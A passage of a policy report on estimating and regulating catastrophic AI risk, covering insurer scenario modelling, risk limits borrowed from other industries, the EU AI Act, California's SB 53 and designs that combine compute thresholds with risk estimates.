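People qualified to do this work are scarce, and companies also want to hire them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. By the time the report came out, one of its authors had moved to Anthropic, another had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge between government and industry, but an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid antagonizing it.

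Governments also have a stake in the result, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A government may prefer a low estimate if it wants its AI industry to beat its rivals, or a high one if it has just suffered an embarrassing incident.

A regulator with its own risk model could at least treat every company alike. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation, the added harm varies tenfold depending on the estimate of existing cybercrime. If the regulator set that estimate for everyone, a company could not pick a convenient one. Each company would supply what it knows best, such as test results and the strength of its safeguards, and the regulator would supply the numbers of attackers and victims.

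If every estimate relied on one official model, any mistake in it would affect them all, and developers would learn which inputs to improve to get a lower score. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several risk models with different assumptions, perhaps built from shared parts such as a common list of attack stages. A company could submit its own estimate beside the official one and explain any large difference. This would take more staff than most regulators have. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' report already worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation have too few resources to keep up with new risks.

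### Insurers and imagined disasters

Insurers already estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government asked them in 2024 what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The government specified the amount of caesium, the wind speed and direction, and which parts of the city would be contaminated.

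Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing the same for AI, repeatedly and on a larger scale. One team writes detailed scenarios of AI disasters. Underwriters, who normally price insurance policies, then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the scenario writers and underwriters revise their work in further rounds. The two groups should stay independent, presumably because people who have invented a vivid disaster are bad at judging how likely it is.

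To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula, the compound Poisson model. Total losses over a period t are

X(t) = Z1 + Z2 + ... + ZN(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. Disasters happen at random, at a fixed average rate. If the sizes of the losses don't depend on how many disasters there are, the average total is the rate multiplied by the length of the period and the average loss.

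Suppose underwriters expect one kind of AI disaster every 50 years on average, with an average loss of $10 billion. The chance of at least one in a given year is about 2%, and the average yearly loss is $200 million. An analyst who used only past incidents would put this risk at zero, because the disaster hasn't happened yet. Carpenter and colleagues divide all possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves disasters from the third group to the second, so underwriters can estimate their risk.

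The result depends heavily on the shape assumed for the losses. In the simplest version, losses follow an exponential curve, so if they average $10 billion, losses above $10 billion are about 8,000 times as common as losses above $100 billion. Under the pattern that Sornette and colleagues found for nuclear accidents, losses above $10 billion would be only five times as common as those above $100 billion. Carpenter and colleagues use a more general model later in the paper, but underwriters can't determine from a formula which shape is right for disasters that nobody has seen. Scenarios can also overlap. If two describe variations of the same attack, adding their losses counts some of the harm twice.

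Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to correct excessive fear as well as complacency, because a detailed story shows how many things would have to go wrong together. That seems plausible for far-fetched scenarios. But underwriters have no more data on AI disasters than other experts do, so their estimates would have most of the same weaknesses.

The usual argument for insurers is that they have money at stake, which gives them a reason to be accurate about the losses they cover. Those losses may be a small part of the harm. Suppose a policy for the disaster above pays at most $1 billion. Payouts would average about $19 million a year, less than a tenth of the $200 million average loss. If the average disaster were twice as bad, the average payout would rise only to about $19.5 million, because nearly every disaster already reaches the limit. The premium would therefore give some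 indication of how often the insurer expects a disaster, but almost none of how bad it would be.

An insurer that excludes AI disasters from its policies has no money at stake in them. Carpenter and colleagues' proposal partly avoids this problem, because they want the underwriters' estimates whether or not anybody sells the insurance. But if nobody sells it, the underwriters lack the financial incentive that makes their estimates attractive.

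### What can be published

Some evidence would be dangerous to publish. A table of success rates for each stage of a biological attack, with and without AI, would show an attacker which stages AI could help with. Publishing only the overall probability and its range would not reveal this. Publishing evidence about training methods mainly helps competitors, although speeding them up may also increase the risk. A company can also withhold evidence because it is embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted page why it was withheld.

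In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks companies' statements about loss of control are too vague to verify, so outsiders should spend less effort auditing those statements and more on producing new evidence. Publishing that evidence would let companies copy one another's safety methods, which they can't easily share in private. It would also bring in scientists who don't profit from faster progress, and show which evaluators do good work.

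METR came fairly close to this standard in its August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, publishing its methods but not its prompts or code. It fell much further short in November, when the evidence concerned how Anthropic builds its models. Full transparency therefore seems achievable when assessing incidents and safeguards, but much harder when assessing the pace of research.

Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more detail than others. For example, the public could see the estimate, its range, the main assumptions and a list of what is missing, while a regulator and a few vetted scientists could see everything. This works only if the people who see everything are allowed to say publicly that the short version is misleading. METR's most useful finding about the August report came from comparing the report's public and private versions,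 but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review.

Such comparisons would be easier with a standard report, in which every company gives the same quantities against the same baseline and explains what has changed since its last report. Anthropic's August report lists changes to two of its thresholds, for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. When a company changes a threshold, the standard could require results under both the old and the new one. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has made a sensible correction or weakened a commitment.

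A duty to publish also gives a company a reason not to look for bad news. Audit powers can reduce this problem if they let auditors run their own tests, question staff without managers present, and see the records behind a report. Auditors who can only read what the company has written will miss whatever it chose not to test for.

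## Could risk estimates replace proxy thresholds in law?

A regulator can act on a risk estimate only if a law or policy sets a limit to compare it with. The limits in other industries vary widely, and a government that copied one for AI could get absurd results.

### How much risk is too much?

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is less strict than it looks beside the UK nuclear limits of one in 10,000 and one in a million a year, because it is per hour and applies to each kind of failure separately. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight-hours, attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's own systems, and divided the result by an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. An airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year and only just met the limit for all 100 kinds would have about a three in 10,000 chance of such a failure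 each year.

Limits expressed in the same unit can also differ widely. Koessler and colleagues give two examples for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities treated a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the corresponding Swiss limits were one in a billion and one in 100 billion, both 100,000 times stricter. Part of the difference may be because a limit for a single site has to be lower than one for a whole industry.

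Righetti estimated that, with a certain level of help from AI, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic with a biological weapon would be 1%. If such an epidemic would kill at least 1,000 people, that is 100 times the level the British transport rules treat as unacceptable. But the estimate without AI, 0.15%, is already 15 times that level, so applying the British limit to total risk would not help a regulator decide whether to allow a particular AI model. A limit on the increase in risk from AI would be more useful, though the increase of 0.85 percentage points is still 85 times the British figure.

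### The choices behind a limit

Before setting a risk limit, regulators have to decide which harms count towards it. US regulators used to set three separate limits for rocket launches, each of 30 in a million per launch, for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but a launch company could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from blast. Regulators applying an AI law would have to make the same decision about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

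Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on harm over 12 months would suit companies' yearly planning but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also suggest counting only direct harms that would not have happened without the model, which would include a cyberattack but leave out the effects of job losses. US nuclear rules apply one limit to people within one mile of a plant and another to people within 50 miles, but an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere.

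Regulators have set acceptable levels of risk in three main ways. Some looked at the risks people already take, such as driving. Most appear to have copied other industries or countries, which may be why so many set the acceptable risk of an individual's death at one in a million per year. A few weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators took aviation as their model because it has good data and an excellent safety record. They calculated how much revenue aviation companies earn for each death, treating revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. This method would work badly for AI because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in a developer's revenue, and a company may earn nothing from a useful model whose weights it gives away.

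Regulators can let the cost of safeguards affect the risk limit itself, or only how much further a company must reduce risk once it is below the limit. Many industries take the second approach and require operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which usually means until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm each year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but a regulator that considered costs grossly disproportionate only above three times the benefit would require it. Critics call the rule vague and say it encourages excessive caution.

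How a law treats uncertainty may matter more for AI than any of these choices. Suppose the limit is $1 billion of added harm a year, and analysts estimate that a model will add $500 million, with a 90% range of about $71 million to $3.5 billion. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the harm exceeds the limit is about 28%. A law that required the regulator to show with 95% confidence that the harm was above the limit would allow the model, but one that required the developer to show with the same confidence that it was below the limit would forbid it. While the ranges are this wide, the choice of who bears the burden of proof will often determine whether a model is allowed.

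People may also accept a risk because they chose to take it, as mountaineers do. Most victims of an AI-enabled attack would never have agreed to the risk, and many would live in countries with no say over the developer. Regulators can partly make up for this by consulting the public, as the US nuclear regulator did when it set its safety goals, or by protecting some groups more strictly. For example, American oil and gas facilities have to meet tighter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

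### Should a limit on risk decide releases?

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting limits on risk. Such limits apply to the harm itself, so companies don't waste effort on harmless abilities. Regulators can state the limits for different dangers in the same unit and make them equally strict. Companies stay free to find cheaper or better safeguards, so the law doesn't lock in methods that may soon be out of date. A limit chosen in advance also makes a company act on its estimate and prevents it from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts the choice of criteria at the planning stage, before anyone analyses a risk.

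The main argument against these limits is that the estimates are unreliable. Companies understand their models and regulators have intelligence about attackers, but neither has both. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates, so fixing the limit may only shift wishful thinking from setting the limit to estimating the risk. To prevent this, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that nobody can steer the overall estimate. But assessors who each see only one stage would struggle to notice how the stages depend on one another.

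Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to foresee or be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators could apply the limits only to large-scale harm from single events, especially where no other company is involved between the developer and the harm. They also accept that the moral choices are hard, since they include putting a value on human life. But developers already make these choices whenever they release a model, usually without saying so. That seems a good reason for someone more accountable to make them openly.

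Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should mainly use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and rely on the capability thresholds for decisions. Suppose the limit is again $1 billion of added harm a year. Analysts use a risk model to estimate the harm from AI at three levels of hacking ability, and get $200 million, $700 million and $2.5 billion. They would set the capability threshold at the third level and require safeguards that prevent at least 60% of the harm from any model that reaches it. A developer would then only have to test which level its model had reached.

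If the estimates are three times too low, the second level already causes $2.1 billion of harm and the threshold is too lax. Capability thresholds set this way therefore still depend on weak estimates. The advantage is that analysts can make the estimates once for many models, in public, with months for criticism and without holding up a release.

Koessler and colleagues would also let risk estimates inform decisions about individual models, as one consideration among several. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit could be required to tell its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to run more tests. Their caution about not relying on estimates alone still seems justified, since the top of SaferAI's later 90% range for one kind of ransomware attack is about 200 times the bottom.

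For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements, and 166 took part. Participants generally wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, and did not want companies or governments to set them alone. They disagreed about the role of training compute, but widely agreed that it should not determine on its own whether a risk is unacceptable. They also worried that companies would underestimate risks to stay below a limit.

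The survey's chart of responses appears to rank the statements by agreement. If so, using risk thresholds to inform release decisions was among the most popular of the proposed uses, and using them to set capability thresholds was the least popular. Koessler and colleagues prioritize these two uses in the opposite order. The survey predates most of the risk estimates for AI, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

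### What EU law already requires

The EU's AI Act already combines a proxy with a duty to assess risk. A provider whose model exceeds or will exceed 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Under Article 52, the provider can argue with its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the full duties apply.

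To designate a model below the compute threshold, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) reproduces. They cover the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's abilities and autonomy, its reach among businesses, and its number of registered users. Reach counts as high if at least 10,000 registered EU businesses can use the model. These criteria are broader than compute, but they are still proxies for the likelihood of harm.

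Likelihood becomes relevant once the Act covers a model. Koessler and colleagues point to Article 56, which requires measures to manage systemic risk to be proportionate and take account of "severity and probability". The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and dates from July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they build a risk model and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. Otherwise they must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and assess the risk again.

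The Code requires risk estimates but sets no common limit. Companies can state an estimate in words such as "moderate", and they write their own criteria for accepting it, mainly as capability levels. According to the European Parliament research service, only official harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a company complies, so following the Code does not. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

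The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

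In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after their recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations.

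The EU has little capacity to assess models directly. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, all 36 staff working on nothing else for 45 weeks a year could complete about 60 assessments. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed the compute threshold. Assessing 30 models for four dangers each would take 120 assessments, about twice what the unit could complete in a year.

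The EU also amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but the main changes concern other parts of the Act. They postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on use, to December 2027 and August 2028, and ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

### What California's law requires

California nearly made the release of AI models depend on their risk. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led to SB 53, which has no such prohibition.

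SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk with the same figures as New York's law, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from an incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

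Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The largest EU fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

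Penalising a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to keep numbers out of the framework. An outsider could show that a company broke a rule against releases that add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year, but it would be nearly impossible to show that it broke a rule against "unacceptable" risk. A legislature that wants numerical estimates will therefore probably have to require them from every company.

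*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular safeguards into law, but a less convincing one against requiring companies to state their risk estimates in comparable units, since that rule would not depend on how the models work.

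### What a law would lose without a proxy

If a law replaced the compute threshold with a limit on estimated risk, a developer would have to estimate its model's risk before it knew whether the law required an estimate. It couldn't complete that estimate until it had trained and tested the model, so duties that apply earlier, such as protecting the weights from theft during training, would have no clear trigger. SB 53 avoids this problem by using a compute threshold. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers any company that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above that threshold.

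The cost would also fall mostly on harmless models. SaferAI's expert study of one kind of ransomware attack cost about $10,000. Studying all nine of its kinds of cyberattack would cost about $90,000 per model, or $90 million for 1,000 models, not counting studies of biological weapons or loss of control. Finding enough experts might be harder than finding the money, since most of those SaferAI approached did not take part.

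Companies could challenge the estimates in court, as they have challenged American limits on chemicals. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the legal limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million in workplace air to one. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because the agency had not shown that the old one left a significant risk. The agency then carried out a numerical risk assessment and set the same limit again in 1987. AI companies would release many generations of models during a seven-year delay.

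American air pollution law is an even closer parallel. From 1970, the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits for hazardous pollutants that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". The agency got caught up in disputes over how much risk that allowed, and it regulated only seven pollutants in 20 years. In 1990, Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and based the main duties on a proxy for risk, the tons a plant could emit. Any plant that could emit ten tons a year of one pollutant, or 25 tons of several combined, had to match the best-controlled plants in its industry. The agency then had eight years to assess the remaining risk and tighten the rules where necessary.

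Congress kept risk assessment but no longer required it before regulators could act. The comparison has limits, because tons of a known chemical are probably a better guide to harm than training compute is, and eight years is far too long for AI. But it suggests that a law based only on risk estimates can protect people less than a cruder law that regulators can apply.

### Three designs for a law

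A legislature could rely on risk estimates alone, use compute to select which models need an estimate, or presume that models above a compute threshold are risky and let developers rebut the presumption. The designs differ most in how they treat models whose compute is a poor indicator of their risk.

Suppose a company with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on a larger model's answers. The model is very good at hacking, and the company plans to publish the weights. A careful estimate would put the added harm at $3 billion a year, with a 90% range of about $430 million to $21 billion. The legal limit is $1 billion, and the harm has about an 82% chance of exceeding it.

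| Design | When the developer knows whether the law applies | This model | A harmless model above the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | After training and a full estimate | Covered, if someone makes a careful estimate before release | Exempt, but only after a full estimate |
| Compute filter, then estimate | Before training | Missed | Needs a full estimate |
| Compute presumption with rebuttal | Before training, unless it wins an exemption | Missed, unless the regulator designates it | Developer can argue for an exemption |

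The estimate-only law is the only one that covers the model automatically, but it would probably work badly. The company would make the first estimate. If it assumed a quarter as much extra phishing and fraud as a neutral analyst would, and these made up nearly all of the harm, it would estimate the total at about $750 million and conclude that it could go ahead. The regulator would have no reason to check, because nothing as visible as a huge training run would draw its attention to the company.

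With a compute filter, nobody would have to estimate the model's risk, because the model is below the EU and American thresholds and the company's revenue is far below California's $500 million threshold. The quality of larger developers' estimates would make no difference.

A right of rebuttal doesn't bring in models below the threshold either, because developers use it only to escape duties. The regulator needs a separate power to do that, as the Commission has under Annex XIII. This model would stand out on the Annex XIII criteria only for its abilities, since it would be small and have no users yet. If the Commission learned of it only after release, it could impose duties on the company but couldn't recall the copies others had downloaded.

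The best remedy is probably a second filter based on ability. Developers would run a cheap standard test on every general-purpose model above some low level of compute before releasing it, and a high score would trigger a full risk estimate. Suppose developers release 1,000 such models a year and 20 are dangerous. The compute threshold selects 50 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. Among the other 950, the test identifies four of the five dangerous models and wrongly selects 5% of the harmless ones.

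| Models that need a full estimate | Estimates a year | Dangerous models selected | Cost at $90,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 20 of 20 | $90 million |
| Above the compute threshold | 50 | 15 of 20 | $4.5 million |
| Above the threshold or with a high test score | about 101 | 19 of 20 | about $9 million |

These numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the cost of the test, but a second filter can find most of the missed models for a small fraction of the cost of estimating every model's risk. In the example, the small company's model would get a high score and need a full estimate before release. The company might then offer vetted access instead of publishing the weights. If vetting works as well as Anterola and colleagues guess, the added harm would fall from $3 billion a year to about $7 million.

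Rebuttal is still useful for harmless models above the compute threshold, and it may be the safest way to give risk estimates legal force. The developer wants the exemption, so it is reasonable to make it prove its case. Suppose the law requires 95% confidence that the added harm is below $1 billion. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of seven, the central estimate must be below about $143 million. If better evidence reduced the possible error to a factor of three, the limit would rise to about $333 million. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better evidence, which they would not have under a rule that used only the central estimate.

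### Using estimates to adjust the proxy

Lawmakers could also use risk estimates to decide where to set a compute threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise the EU threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. California will review its definitions every year from 2027. The Carnegie Endowment has pointed out that models below the state's threshold can still be risky, giving the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

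Such reviews could examine how much of the estimated harm comes from models below the threshold. If lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would cover 30 more models and $5 billion more of the estimated yearly harm, legislators could compare the $5 billion with the cost to those models' developers. Even rough estimates could be useful, because an error that changed every model's estimate by the same factor would change the $5 billion but not the share of harm that the lower threshold would cover.

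Some legislators now want to use compute for much more than selecting models. California legislators introduced several AI bills on December 7, 2026, and *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines two of them. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of compute that companies can devote to AI research, delay the use of new models for that research, and potentially limit how fast capabilities advance, with the government adjusting the limits over time. Such a compute limit would restrict what developers may do, so the government would need much stronger evidence about risk to set it than to decide which companies must file a report.
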